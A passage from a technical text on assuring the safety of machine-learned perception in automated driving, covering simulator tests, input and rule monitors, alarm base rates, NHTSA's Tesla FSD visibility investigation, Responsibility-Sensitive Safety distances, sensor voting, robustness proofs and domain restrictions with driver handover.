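The team tested the complete brake, SMIRK, in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of figure, position, speed and angle so that every pair of values occurred at least once. It added 13 scenarios with geometric shapes and repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

Even so, the car hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. SMIRK detected the danger in the first possible frame but could hardly slow the car before impact. No monitor would have helped, because the detector had worked correctly.

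Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker. Even if the 50 runs with pedestrians were independent random trials, the absence of failures would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%.

#### What the simulator leaves open

The simulator contains only what a script puts there, so the network saw little besides pedestrians, moving clouds and geometric shapes. On a real motorway it would also meet tarpaulins, torn tyres, dogs and pictures of people on the backs of lorries, and its success with cubes is little evidence of how it would handle these. The radar was also simplified, with one signature for all people and another for all shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results, and warn that SMIRK must never control a real vehicle.

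### Testing for the unfamiliar without a definition of the familiar

Burton and Herd raise a more basic objection to unfamiliar-input detectors. Engineers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to test a detector, and they have to know what counts as familiar to choose those examples. Nobody has a complete definition of a pedestrian or of everything a road may contain, so the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is uncertain. Unfamiliar inputs are also rare, and when the model fails on one, engineers can hardly tell whether unfamiliarity was the cause, so it is unclear how much even a perfect detector would reduce the overall failure rate.

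SMIRK illustrates the first difficulty. Its safety requirements relied on the ODD to define what was familiar, but its autoencoder used the training data. The road worker was within the ODD but unfamiliar relative to the training data.

Burton and Herd propose several remedies. Engineers can run dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images, which measure how well the detector recognises the unusual cases that someone anticipated. They can restrict the environment or simplify the task to detecting any obstacle, so that less depends on the definition of a pedestrian. They can also keep collecting observations after release.

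Another of their remedies is a safety analysis, supported by experiments, of how often unfamiliar inputs occur and whether they cause errors. This comes closest to answering the objection, because engineers can then judge the monitor by the errors it catches. Suppose the pilot's detector misses 19 people in 10,000 staged encounters and the monitor raises an alarm in time for 12 of them. The monitor has caught 63% of the misses, and engineers can calculate this without defining "familiar". But the figure applies only to the kinds of encounter they staged.

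### Monitoring a written rule

Engineers can monitor whether the model meets a safety rule instead of whether its input is familiar. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) translate such rules into formulas with exact times and limits, and software generates the monitor from these formulas. Their example rule requires the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

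The simulator test of the monitor covered 100 ordinary drives and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult drives, the detector failed without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of the failures it caught, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area.

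These are good results from a small sample. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures, so the true detection rate could be between about 79% and 99%. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary drives, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive. The experiment also counted a failure when the detector broke the same requirement that the monitor was built to check, which makes the task easier than catching failures in general.

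In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a specification gap, because no rule prohibited it. They propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. Engineers can check that in a simulator, which stores the true class of every object, but a car on the road does not have this information. The pilot would need a rule it can check, for instance that any upright figure on the carriageway counts as a person.

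### How many alarms are true

An alarm can be wrong most of the time even if the monitor looks accurate. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 lies outside the domain, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of such stretches and on 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 stretches, 100 lie outside the domain and cause 95 true alarms. The other 99,900 cause 999 false ones. Only 95 of 1,094 alarms are true, or about 9%. In general,

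**share of true alarms = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)**

where r is the share of stretches outside the domain, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Raising the detection rate barely changes the result. Even with perfect detection, only 9.1% of the alarms would be true. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps much more:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
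| 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

Tests can hide the problem if they put the car outside its domain more often than real driving does. If half of the test stretches lay outside the domain, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. An assessor should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and combine them with a realistic estimate of how often the car leaves its domain.

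Whether a share of 9% is acceptable depends on how the car responds. If a stretch is one kilometre long and the pilot averages 20 km/h in queues, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every five hours. Drivers would probably tolerate a slight slowdown that often, but not an emergency stop.

The number of tests depends on what the engineers want to claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of cases outside the domain, they need 59 independent cases of that kind without a missed alarm. They need 2,995 ordinary stretches without an alarm to claim, with the same confidence, a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

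### Monitors that fail together with the model

The monitor also has to catch the encounters in which the detector fails. In an earlier example, the pilot's detector missed 3.5 people in 1,000 encounters, and 2.5 of those misses came from five encounters outside the written assumptions. Suppose a monitor recognises 60% of those five encounters and the car responds safely each time. If the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not the detector fails, the 2.5 misses fall to 1 and the total falls to 2.0, which just meets the limit.

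But the monitor and the detector may fail in the same encounters. A monitor that recognises 60% of the encounters outside the assumptions misses two of the five. If the detector also misses the person in both, the total is 3.0. To meet the limit even in this worst case, the monitor has to recognise about 80% of them.

A monitor and the detector it checks are likely to fail together when both depend on the same camera or data. An autoencoder trained on the detector's images shares their gaps and labelling errors. If annotators overlooked a mechanic under a van, the autoencoder was still trained on such images, so it raises no alarm when the detector misses a mechanic there. A monitor that uses radar, or a simple count of overexposed pixels, is less likely to fail for the same reason as the detector.

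### Alarms that come too late

The pilot gives its driver ten seconds to take over, and at 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time. If the monitor detects a fog bank only when the car enters it, the pilot must keep driving in the fog until the driver takes over.

Plausibility checks have even less time. The pilot processes 20 frames per second, so if it loses a person for 12 frames, the car travels 10 metres in those 0.6 seconds, which is more than its reserve of 8.5 metres. Engineers often have a check wait for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm, to filter out random errors, but the car travels another 0.8 metres during each additional frame.

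#### Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, performs in reduced visibility. The investigation focuses on late alarms. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

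NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Checking detections over time might catch a vehicle that disappears, but the car would need another sensor to catch one that the cameras never detected.

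Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation covered only crashes, so the cases do not show how often the software warns drivers in time. The number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

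On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation into Tesla FSD in low visibility to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. It was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information.

The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, would suit any monitor of this kind. For each condition that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA wants to know the time

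- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it,
- from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage,
- from first detection to the driver alert, and
- from the alert to disengagement.

In the letter, NHTSA also requests a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise, which would show where the monitor offers no protection. It also asks about an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception.

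A timely alert can still fail if the driver does not notice it. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites the news site Electrek.

#### Zoox and smoke

A driverless robotaxi has nobody to warn, so an alarm is useful only if the car itself can respond safely. In July 2026, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke could confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on makers of autonomous vehicles to improve how their cars respond in emergencies.

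Smoke is difficult for a monitor because it scatters light and can impair both cameras and laser scanners. Comparing their outputs may then show no disagreement, although radar would be less affected. Smoke may also mean that firefighters are on the road, so the monitor needs to do more than recognise poor visibility.

If a car fails to recognise smoke, the problem is a performance gap if the engineers required it to do so, and a specification gap if they did not. The weather limits that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance set for their parking car cover rain, fog and snow, but not smoke. A domain monitor built from those limits would raise an alarm in smoke only if it misclassified the smoke as fog.

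## Bounding what a wrong output can cause

If the detector misses a person on the carriageway and no monitor raises an alarm, the car drives as if the person weren't there. A bound limits the harm this can cause. Engineers can limit the car's actions, let a second system overrule the planner, enforce a safe distance, or use voting among several sensors. Each bound rests on assumptions, and those about perception matter most. For example, a checker that uses the planner's list of objects can't protect a person who is missing from that list.

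### Limits on steering and braking

The simplest bounds need no perception. The lane-keeping limiter in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* caps the steering just by comparing a command with a fixed limit. It has to meet ASIL D because a driver could not counteract a sudden full turn, even with both hands on the wheel. The lane detection is much more complex but usually needs no ASIL.

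The cap works because the driver reacts quickly. If the car has 0.8 metres of space on each side in its lane and a wrong command accelerates it sideways at 0.5 m/s², it leaves the lane after about 1.8 seconds, which may be enough time for an attentive driver to react. The traffic-jam pilot gives its driver ten seconds to take over. Keeping the car in its lane for that long would require a cap of 0.016 m/s². The pilot could then not follow even a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, which requires 0.28 m/s² at 60 km/h.

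A cap on braking has a similar drawback. If the pilot could never brake harder than 3 m/s², unnecessary stops would be less dangerous for the vehicle behind. But if the detector reported a person 40 metres ahead, the car would hit them at about 34 km/h. Actuation limits therefore protect well against commands that are never needed, such as a full turn at speed, but poorly against those that are sometimes needed. They don't help when the wrong output is to do nothing.

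### A checker and a fallback beside the planner

A trained planner is hard to verify, so developers can place a simpler system beside it. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the basic form, in which a primary module drives, a detection function monitors it, and control passes to a verified fallback module as soon as the detection function reports a fault or an attack. Even a perfect fallback does not help if the detection function misses the fault or attack.

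The switch also has to happen early enough for the vehicle to stop. The pilot's stopping distance is 31.5 metres, and the vehicle travels another 0.8 metres between two camera frames, so the checker has to reject the planner's path while the obstacle is still at least 32.3 metres away.

*SafetyNet* (2021) tests such a layer around a learned planner. The layer switches to a fallback path mainly when the planned path

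- leaves the drivable surface,
- touches a static obstacle or the predicted path of another road user,
- leaves an infeasible gap to another road user, or
- requires the steering to change too abruptly.

In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. Passive behaviour, such as driving too hesitantly, rose by 29.5%. The reductions are large gains against planning errors. But a check against predicted paths covers only road users the system has perceived, so the figures are little evidence of how well the layer works when the system misses a pedestrian.

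*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several architectures in simulated traffic. Designs with only two channels had more collisions when the same kind of fault affected both channels' world models, so that the fallback shared the primary system's errors. A third channel clearly increased how often the car could keep driving, although that channel had its own limitations.

#### Checking answers that are not yes or no

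A majority vote works for the decision to brake, but three systems that predict where the lane runs may give three different answers. Mobileye, which develops driving systems, uses a *Primary-Guardian-Fallback* rule for such cases. The primary and the fallback each predict the lane, and the guardian checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if it passes this check and the fallback's if it doesn't.

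The result is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, the combined failure probability is about 3 in a million, the same as for a majority vote. Without independence, it can be as high as 1 in 1,000 or slightly higher.

BMW's production system combines both ideas. A comfort channel plans the drive using fused data from all sensors. Separate safety checks each use a single sensor, so they don't depend on the fused data. If the car violates at least two of their constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path.

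#### What a second view of the road is worth

In an example with invented figures, the pilot's detector misses 1.9 people in 1,000. The engineers add a checker that can brake on its own, using a radar that misses 50 in 1,000.

| What the checker relies on | People missed by both, in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The detector's own list of objects | 1.9 |
| A radar that misses half of the people the camera misses | 0.95 |
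| A radar whose misses are independent of the camera's | 0.095 |

Even a mediocre sensor can effectively limit the harm from the camera's misses if it fails in different encounters than the camera does. The drawback is needless braking. If the radar caused one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 hours, that would be 20 times the pilot's limit of one in 200,000 hours. Requiring the camera to confirm each stop would remove many false alarms, but the car would again fail to stop when the camera missed something. Braking gently at first would ease this conflict if the radar's range is long enough.

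An end-to-end network may not output object detections, so its checker needs its own perception. *Argus* (2025) proposes a safety assurance framework for end-to-end driving systems.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs a rule for when a situation becomes dangerous. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of such rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a collision. They don't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

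For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

**d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)**

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. After that, the rear car brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance and the last the braking distance of the front car.

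#### A worked distance

Suppose the pilot and the car ahead both travel at 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The distance is

**8.33 + 0.25 + 26.01 − 17.36 = 17.2 metres**

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 17.2 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 20.7 m |
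| The response takes 0.7 seconds | 22.0 m |
| The pilot's car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 30.2 m |
| The object ahead is stationary | 34.6 m |

The last figure is about 3 metres more than the pilot's stopping distance of 31.5 metres, because RSS allows for the car accelerating before it brakes. If a detector reported a person at 40 metres, the reserve would then be 5.4 metres instead of 8.5. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving services that run on computers outside the car, where any network delay adds to the response time.

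#### What the proof covers

When the distance falls below d, the car must make a *proper response*. During the response time it may accelerate by at most a, and then it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that this prevents rear-end collisions. The car starts at a safe distance, and each dangerous period ends without a collision, either at a safe distance or at a standstill. The car can apply the rule to each other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit, so the calculation stays manageable in dense traffic.

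*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules, but the proof does not cover the network that supplies the positions and speeds. The proof also holds only if the other road users keep to certain constraints, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains. If the car ahead brakes harder than B, or hits a wall and stops at once, the rear car may run into it.

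Choosing a very large B would cover such cases, but the car would treat every moving vehicle as if it were stationary and keep 34.6 metres away instead of 17.2. In a traffic jam, other vehicles would constantly move into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

Road conditions can also invalidate the proof, even when everyone obeys the rules. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in the environment can make a safe situation unsafe. If the pilot follows at 18 metres and drives onto a slippery patch where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the required distance rises to 30.2 metres. Assuming the worst grip at all times would avoid this but require much larger gaps. The paper instead considers parameters for narrow sets of conditions, which leaves some probability that the car has selected the wrong set.

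*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that the responses can be unpleasant. In *The Safety Shell*'s simulations, RSS braked at 8 m/s², and the car could not continue whenever an object stayed in front of it. The three-channel design needed such hard braking in only one of the tests, at speeds above 10 m/s.

RSS can close some specification gaps. Its rule about limited visibility applies to the person who steps out between two lorries 15 metres ahead. With the values above, the car can stop within 15 metres from about 35 km/h, so the rule would limit the pilot to that speed beside standing lorries, but only if someone has specified that people may be hidden there.

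#### Carrying perception errors into the distance

RSS assumes that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they move. An error in this information matters if it makes an unsafe action look safe. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of failing to recognise an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which is harmless because the car would have done the same thing if it had recognised the object.

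*PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to uncertain perception. The car works with the set of all descriptions of the road that are credible at a chosen confidence level, instead of a single description. It represents a speed as a range, and may replace the class "car" with the broader class "obstacle". An action counts as safe only if it is safe for every description in the set. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the confidence in the set is then a lower bound on the probability that the permitted actions are safe.

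For the pilot, suppose the position of the car ahead is uncertain by 1 metre and its speed by 5 km/h. In the worst case, the car is 1 metre closer than measured and travels at 55 km/h, so the last term of the formula shrinks from 17.36 to 14.59 metres. This raises the required distance from 17.2 to 20.0 metres, and the position uncertainty adds 1 metre, so the pilot has to keep a measured distance of 21 metres.

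Engineers have to choose the confidence level for a range, as they do with conformal prediction. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) uses a risk threshold, which limits the probability that the distance needed is larger than the one applied. If the speed error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would require 20.6 metres and one of 1 in a million 22.3 metres, before any allowance for position. The thousandfold stricter threshold would add only 1.7 metres, but that figure is misleadingly small, because real sensors also make gross errors that would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

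Czarnecki's slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, assign different confidence levels to different tasks. Determining whether something blocks the lane requires an error level of 10⁻⁹. Determining whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a stationary object requires only 10⁻⁴, since the car can stop if it is unsure. The slides conclude that machine learning could not be assured to the level that collision avoidance requires. This is understandable, because supporting 10⁻⁹ by testing alone would take about three billion independent cases without an error. The slides also conclude that RSS drives more cautiously than people do, for instance when merging.

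A missed person is the hardest case for all these methods. A distance margin can be applied only to an object that has been detected. The set of credible descriptions protects a missed person only if at least one description includes somebody in the apparently empty lane, and a car that always allowed for that could never move. A more practical rule is to drive only as far as another sensor has positively confirmed that the lane is free, which again requires finding independent sensors.

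### A vote of two out of three

In the vote that Werling and colleagues use as an example, three sensors (camera, radar and lidar) miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect the person. To avoid claiming that the first sensor never fails, the framework adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters:

**p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002, p₃ = 3/1,002**

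The vote fails if two or three sensors miss the same person. If they fail independently, the probability is

**p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵**

The last term corrects for triple-counting the case in which all three fail. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system as a black box, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss. Knowing the design and assuming independence together reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100.

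Two out of three is a compromise between missing people and braking for nothing. Suppose each sensor also reports a person who isn't there in 1 of 1,000 situations. With independent errors, the three possible rules compare as follows:

| The car brakes if | Missed people per million encounters | False braking per million situations |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports a person | 0.006 | about 3,000 |
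| At least two do | 11 | 3 |
| All three do | about 6,000 | 0.001 |

Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) also reports that braking whenever any sensor signals for it makes unnecessary braking three times as frequent.

Redundancy does not necessarily make the individual sensors cheaper to develop. ISO 26262 lets developers lower the integrity level of redundant parts only if each part meets the original requirement by itself. A sensor that sometimes misses people does not meet it, so in BMW's example each sensor has to keep the full integrity level.

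#### Causes that affect all sensors

The result changes greatly if the sensors share a cause of failure. Suppose dense spray blinds all three in 1 of 10,000 encounters, an invented figure. This adds 10 × 10⁻⁵, about nine times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ from independent failures, and brings the total to about 11 × 10⁻⁵. Improving each sensor's performance in clear air would hardly reduce that total.

The 1,000 encounters would probably not have revealed the problem, because there is a 90% chance that none of them includes such spray. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a shared failure. Lowering that limit to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would take over 270,000, more than the black-box test was supposed to need. The saving in data therefore depends on independence, which the engineers have to justify by other means because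 the data cannot establish it.

One way is to use sensors that work on different physical principles. BMW's example also trains the three channels on independent datasets. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) goes further and describes two completely separate self-driving systems. Different sensors can still share a weakness. For example, radar and lidar both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, so a person standing still may be invisible to both.

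A vote also leaves the doubt about the specification, because all three channels can share a gap in the requirements or the labelling guideline.

#### How BMW analyses dependent failures

Werling and colleagues start from conditions that affect several parts of the system at once. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. An analysis that treats these distances as independent underestimates how often late detection coincides with a long braking distance.

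The same happens with two sensors. Suppose a radar and a lidar each miss 2% of people who stand still and 0.1% of people who move, and one person in ten stands still. Each sensor then misses 0.29% of people on average, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.84 joint misses per 100,000 encounters. Calculating the joint misses for each group and adding them gives 4.1, nearly five times as many, even though the sensors fail independently within each group.

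BMW's method has four steps:

1. *Choose what to measure.* In the example of a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, this is the distance at which each channel locates the vehicle accurately enough. A simple pass or fail would count a slightly late detection as a complete miss.
2. *Find the conditions that matter.* Engineers vary several conditions on a test track, such as speed, rain and the angle of the blocking vehicle. Combining them matters. In a demonstration with artificial data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time missed the effect of the angle, while 96 trials with all combinations found it. Even a weak influence stays in the analysis if it affects several channels.
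3. *Draw the dependencies.* A Bayesian network links each cause to its effects, and the engineers estimate each link from data. If the errors of two measurements still rise and fall together after that, they model the remaining correlation directly.
4. *Simulate many encounters.* The computer draws the conditions first and then a detection distance for each channel. The vote triggers at the middle one of the three distances, since that is when the second sensor responds.

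If the pilot used such a vote and its channels detected a person at 45, 38 and 20 metres, it would start to react at 38 metres and stop in time. If spray reduced the distances to 30, 25 and 14 metres, it would react at 25 metres, too late to stop. A simulation that drew each distance independently would produce combinations like this too rarely.

The method can include only causes somebody has identified. Werling and colleagues also note that the strength of a dependency is hard to estimate when failures are rare, as they usually are with good sensors.

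In their example, the vote was not enough. Even the independent estimate of the failure probability, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, was 22 times the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the simulated injury risk was far above its limit. The sensors reacted late mainly because they waited for several consistent readings, but removing this delay would have caused more false braking. A lower top speed would have made the function much less useful. The engineers instead limited the difference in speed between the car and traffic in neighbouring lanes.

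Such a limit would also help the person between the two lorries, because the pilot could slow down before anyone was visible. To do this, the pilot needs only the speed of the lorries, which are much easier to detect than a person.

### Proofs about the network

Engineers use *formal robustness verification* to try to prove that certain changes to an image cannot make the network wrong, whereas the bounds so far allow for wrong outputs. They take an image that the network handles correctly and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε. The proof covers all the images within that range, which are too many to test one by one.

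Suppose a small network takes the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and reports a person if the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.7. If each brightness can change by at most ε, the worst change darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which lowers the score by 5ε. The network therefore still reports the person as long as ε is below 0.14.

Real networks are much harder to verify because they contain units that switch on or off depending on their input. If the allowed changes leave 50 of these units undecided, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations, and a camera network has far more than 50 such units. Verification software avoids checking most of the combinations by calculating a range for each unit, as in the small example. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the software may fail to prove something that is true.

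Whether a proof is feasible therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as its size. It also depends on ε, because a smaller ε leaves fewer switches undecided. A claim that a detector is "formally verified" means little without the exact network, the allowed change and the share of images for which the proof succeeded.

Rain usually changes an image by more than the proof covers. In an image with 256 levels of brightness, a proof might cover changes of up to 2 levels in each pixel, but a drop on the lens can change a group of pixels by 100. Moving the whole image by one pixel can also exceed the limit along every sharp edge. Engineers can instead try to prove results for a mathematical model of rain, but they still have to show that real rain behaves like the model.

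Such a proof covers only small changes to the images it was made for, so it doesn't extend to new kinds of object. For example, a proof for 1,000 images of people in ordinary clothes doesn't cover a person wrapped in a blanket, whose image isn't close to any of them pixel by pixel. The proof also doesn't show that the network's output is correct. If the network misses a person in the original image, verification can show only that it will still miss them when the image changes slightly. Verification is done before the car is on the road, so it causes no needless braking, but it removes only a small part of the uncertainty about performance and none of the uncertainty about the specification.

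*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) verifies the behaviour of the whole vision-guided system instead. Its model gives ranges for the probabilities of what happens next, and a separate validation step measures how far the guarantee applies to the real world. For the pilot, the model might assume that the detector misses a person in 5% to 20% of frames, depending on the distance. If the real detector misses a person in dark clothing in every frame, its miss rate is outside that range and the guarantee does not apply.

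## Restricting where and when the function may run

If the pilot's detector misses too many people on wet, unlit roads at night, and neither retraining nor a second sensor helps enough, the engineers can still bar the pilot from driving in those conditions. This narrows the assumptions A in the safety contract, and the driver takes over on the excluded stretches.

### Fewer cases to specify and more data for each

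A restriction reduces uncertainty about the specification because the engineers have fewer situations to describe. If the pilot stays out of construction sites, they don't have to specify how it follows temporary lane markings or how close to a worker it may pass. In the stop-sign example, six conditions gave 1,728 combinations. Excluding only the worst levels of rain and fog leaves 972.

A restriction also reduces uncertainty about performance, because the same number of tests is spread over fewer situations. Suppose the engineers can stage 6,000 encounters and divide them equally among eight situations. Each situation gets 750, and if the pilot has no misses in those 750, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 4 in 1,000. If the pilot runs only by day, four situations remain with 1,500 encounters each, and a run without misses is then enough to support the limit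 of 2 in 1,000.

Restricting the function also requires engineers to define the boundary and show that the car stays within it. "Construction site", for example, is hardly easier to define than "person". The term might cover a single cone, a mower on the verge or a lorry with a flashing arrow.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, changing the definition of the product usually reduces risk more than any other measure. Engineers must then reassess the hazards, including any the change creates. For the pilot, one new hazard is that the car may stop in its lane because it has reached the edge of its domain.

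### The procedure

1. *Find the weak conditions.* The engineers sort the test results by condition and look for high failure rates and for thin evidence. Fog at dawn or dusk in the CUBICS test had both.
2. *Exclude them, with a margin.* If the tests cover rain up to 2.5 millimetres an hour and the car measures rain with an error of half a millimetre, the pilot should stop operating at 2.
3. *Make the limit detectable.* If the car cannot sense the condition itself, the engineers can use a substitute that excludes more. A map can mark unlit stretches, for example, even though some of them are bright enough under a full moon.
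4. *Define the exit.* The engineers decide when the car asks the driver to take over and what it does if nobody responds.
5. *Recompute the risk.* The new estimate has to include the periods that the car fails to recognise and the risk of the exits themselves.
6. *Widen step by step.* The engineers readmit one condition at a time, once the evidence for it meets the same limit as the rest.

The first step works only for conditions that somebody recorded, and not every condition in which the function performs poorly can become a restriction. For example, the pilot cannot exclude encounters with people in blankets, because the car would have to detect the person to determine that it should not be driving.

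### What an exclusion gains

The calculation uses the detector that misses 3.7 people in 1,000 when three encounters in ten happen at night. Suppose wet, unlit nights make up 2% of the pilot's driving time and 2% of its encounters, and the detector's miss rate there is 50 times the average for all other conditions. The share of all misses that falls in those nights is

**0.02 × 50 / (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.505**

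or about half. For 100,000 encounters, the result is:

| Rule | Encounters left to the pilot | Missed people | Misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 100,000 | 370 | 3.70 |
| Pilot never runs on wet, unlit nights | 98,000 | 183 | 1.87 |
| Car fails to recognise one such period in five | 98,400 | 220 | 2.24 |

If the car recognises every period in which the function is not allowed to run, the restriction halves the detector's misses and brings them within the limit of 2 in 1,000. If the car fails to recognise one in five of these periods, misses fall by only about 40% and remain above the limit. The car has to recognise about 93% of these periods for the detector to meet the limit.

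The 2,000 excluded encounters still happen, but a human is driving. The exclusion makes the road safer only if drivers miss fewer than 93 in 1,000 of those people, which is the detector's miss rate in the same conditions. Most drivers probably do, but one who was watching a film just before taking over may not.

#### A stricter benchmark

Under a positive risk balance, the pilot must be safer than human drivers in the conditions where it runs. Werling and colleagues point out that excluding difficult conditions can tighten the limit on the pilot's risk, because human drivers also crash less in easy ones.

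In the example, the effect can change whether the detector passes. Suppose human drivers in traffic jams cause four times as many severe injuries per hour on wet, unlit nights as at other times. Excluding those nights lowers the human rate by about 6% and the limit from 2 to 1.89 missed reactions in 1,000. The detector still passes with 1.87. If the factor is five, the limit falls to 1.85 and the detector fails.

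The integrity levels in ISO 26262 come from a fixed table, so they do not change with the benchmark. Werling and colleagues warn that these levels can be too optimistic for a domain in which people drive especially safely.

### Handing over to the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for leaving the domain. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else, and allows them to run only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It divides exits from the domain into two kinds.

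A *planned event* is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must issue the takeover request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does not respond. An *unplanned event* is one not known until the car detects it during the drive. The regulation's examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The car must issue the request for these as soon as it detects them.

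If the driver does not respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car should brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. These two values determine how far ahead of a planned event the request has to come:

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
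| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

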